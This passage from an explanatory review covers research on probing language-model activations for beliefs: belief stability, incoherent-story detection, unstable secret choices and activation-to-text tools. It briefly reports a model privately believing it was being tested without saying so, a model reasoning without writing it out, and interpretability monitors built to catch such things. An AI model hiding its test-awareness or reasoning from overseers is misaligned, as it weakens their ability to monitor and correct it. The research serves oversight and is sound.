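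The readings seem to contain some information about behaviour. The main aim of the study was to measure a belief's stability. The probe reads the belief together with each of the other statements the model doesn't disbelieve, and stability is the share of those statements that leave the belief above a threshold. If the belief stays above the threshold with 880 of 1,000 such statements, its stability is 0.88, which is about average for cities. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo less stable.

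Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then had a simulated user challenge each one three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence changed more on the less stable beliefs. The typical difference was only one to three percentage points per challenge, and it was clearly more than chance in 11 of the 36 combinations. This is modest evidence that a probe can reveal something about how beliefs relate to one another that the strength of each belief does not. High stability doesn't show that a belief is true, since a false belief can also survive every challenge.

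### When readings and answers disagree

A probe is most useful if it can reveal something that the model's answers leave out. Kaiser and Enderby used probes to test whether models that deny being sentient internally treat those denials as false. They asked Qwen3 32B 51 questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", as well as negated versions, and then asked the same questions about humans. The model attributed experiences to humans but denied having them itself. The probes showed no clear sign that the model treated its denials as false, and results for other models were similar.

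The denials and the probe readings broadly agreed, but only in the contexts that Kaiser and Enderby tested. Lampinen and colleagues found that replaying a conversation about machine consciousness could reverse a probe's readings on questions of this kind. Kaiser and Enderby also say the coherence standard was only "partially satisfied" in their study, because readings for a question and its negation did not always match.

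#### Stories that contradict themselves

In other cases, the activations contain information that the model's answers don't use. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 pairs of nearly identical short stories, most of them from research on how people read. In one story of each pair, an earlier passage conflicts with a later sentence. For example, Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger, or Tim puts on old faded jeans to go to a formal restaurant.

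The researchers trained a probe to distinguish the coherent and incoherent versions of a story, using the activations at the end of the conflicting sentence. It was right about 80% of the time on stories it had not seen. They also asked six models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. Four of the models rated the coherent stories less than one point higher than the incoherent ones on average. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with a gap of 1.66 points. Asking for a true-or-false answer about whether a story was coherent didn't help. The two reasoning models also had trouble, and models often called harmless details incoherent in their written reasoning.

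The comparison favours the probe, so it does not establish that the models had information about the conflict and failed to report it. The probe learned from labelled examples of this exact task, whereas the models had only an instruction. The researchers also read the activations at the conflict, but the models gave their ratings after the whole story. When the researchers moved the probe to the end of the story, its accuracy fell sharply, to between 50% and 60% for the smaller models. The probe was most accurate there on Llama 3.1 70B, which also gave the best ratings. The information may have faded by the end of the story, or it may have stayed at the earlier sentence, where attention could still have retrieved it.

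The probe may also have been detecting surprise. All the models gave the conflicting sentence a lower probability than the same sentence in the coherent version. But a sentence can be surprising without contradicting anything. For example, it is unusual for a vegetarian to order a cheeseburger, but not impossible. The models were also more sensitive to conflicts with a setting, such as jeans in a formal restaurant, than to conflicts with a character's traits. Human readers don't show this difference. de Langis and colleagues suggest that the models relied more on knowledge of what usually happens than on what the story had established.

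#### A secret choice that changes

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, researchers also asked a model which of ten items it had secretly chosen in the twenty-questions game described earlier. They asked after each turn in a copy of the conversation, so the question did not appear in the game itself.

When the items were numbers, GPT-4o named a different number from the turn before 43% of the time, and it changed its number at least once in every game. However, a second model that judged its answers found no contradictions. A model that has said only that its number is even and below 50, for instance, can switch from 34 to 38 without contradicting itself. Other models did contradict themselves, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which did so in 81% of the number games.

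The researchers call this method probing and describe the changes as shifts in the model's internal belief. But they asked a question in separate contexts and recorded the answers, so the evidence is a series of self-reports that contradict one another. GPT-4o may have stored a choice that later changed, or, as in the earlier penguin example, it may never have made one. Only reading its activations could help decide between these explanations. The models kept to the chosen item when it appeared in the text, which fits the idea that they had nowhere else to store it.

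Training can also change the answers and the reported choice separately. Before any extra training, Qwen 2.5 14B named a new number on 37% of turns and contradicted itself in every game. Penalising it for shifting its probabilities over the ten numbers reduced the changes to 14% of turns, but it still contradicted itself in every game. Ordinary training on examples from games without contradictions reduced contradictions to 14% of games, but the model still named a new number on 32% of turns. Training a model to avoid visible contradictions could therefore leave its reported choice almost as unstable as before.

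### Translating activations into text

A truth probe gives one number for a statement the tester supplies. Newer tools describe the activations in ordinary language, so the tester doesn't have to guess what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of a model together (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One turns activations into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the higher the reward.

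This favors descriptions that include information that matters, but the training doesn't directly reward them for being accurate or even understandable. The descriptions did become more informative during training. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked such cases with other methods, which was necessary because a description can help to rebuild the activations and still contain false details. Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that removes noise and filters out spurious words.

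Developers want these tools partly because they expect to learn less from what models write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools. But according to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

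Such a description covers the activations at one point in one conversation. It could help explain a contradiction that a tester has already found, for instance by showing that a model was recalling the wrong birth year when it gave Lúcio Costa's age. It does not list what the model would say in other conversations. Neither team now expects to produce a complete account of a model's workings soon.

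### From single readings to the whole set

A probe can still add evidence to a self-report, because instructions to give false answers may not affect its readings. Kaiser and Enderby used logistic regression to find the direction that best separates the labelled examples, and the resulting probe gave stable readings even when they told models to deceive. If a well-tested probe's reading contradicts a model's reported belief, a tester has good reason to investigate.

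A tester who uses a probe still has to choose the statements and contexts, then check whether the scores fit together. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 97% to each of 26 statements: "A is older than B", "B is older than C", and so on to "Z is older than A". Any two of these scores are coherent together, but the full set is not. At least one statement must be false, so the statements' probabilities of being false must add up to at least 100%. Here they add up to only 26 × 3%, or 78%.

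If the probe had given each statement 96% instead, the total would be 104%, and the scores would be coherent. That is a difference of one percentage point per statement, which is smaller than the typical adjustment of 1.5 points even for cities in the study by Dies and colleagues. A probe would need to be more precise than that to show whether the model's beliefs about these 26 people are coherent, and the tester would still have to add up all 26 scores.
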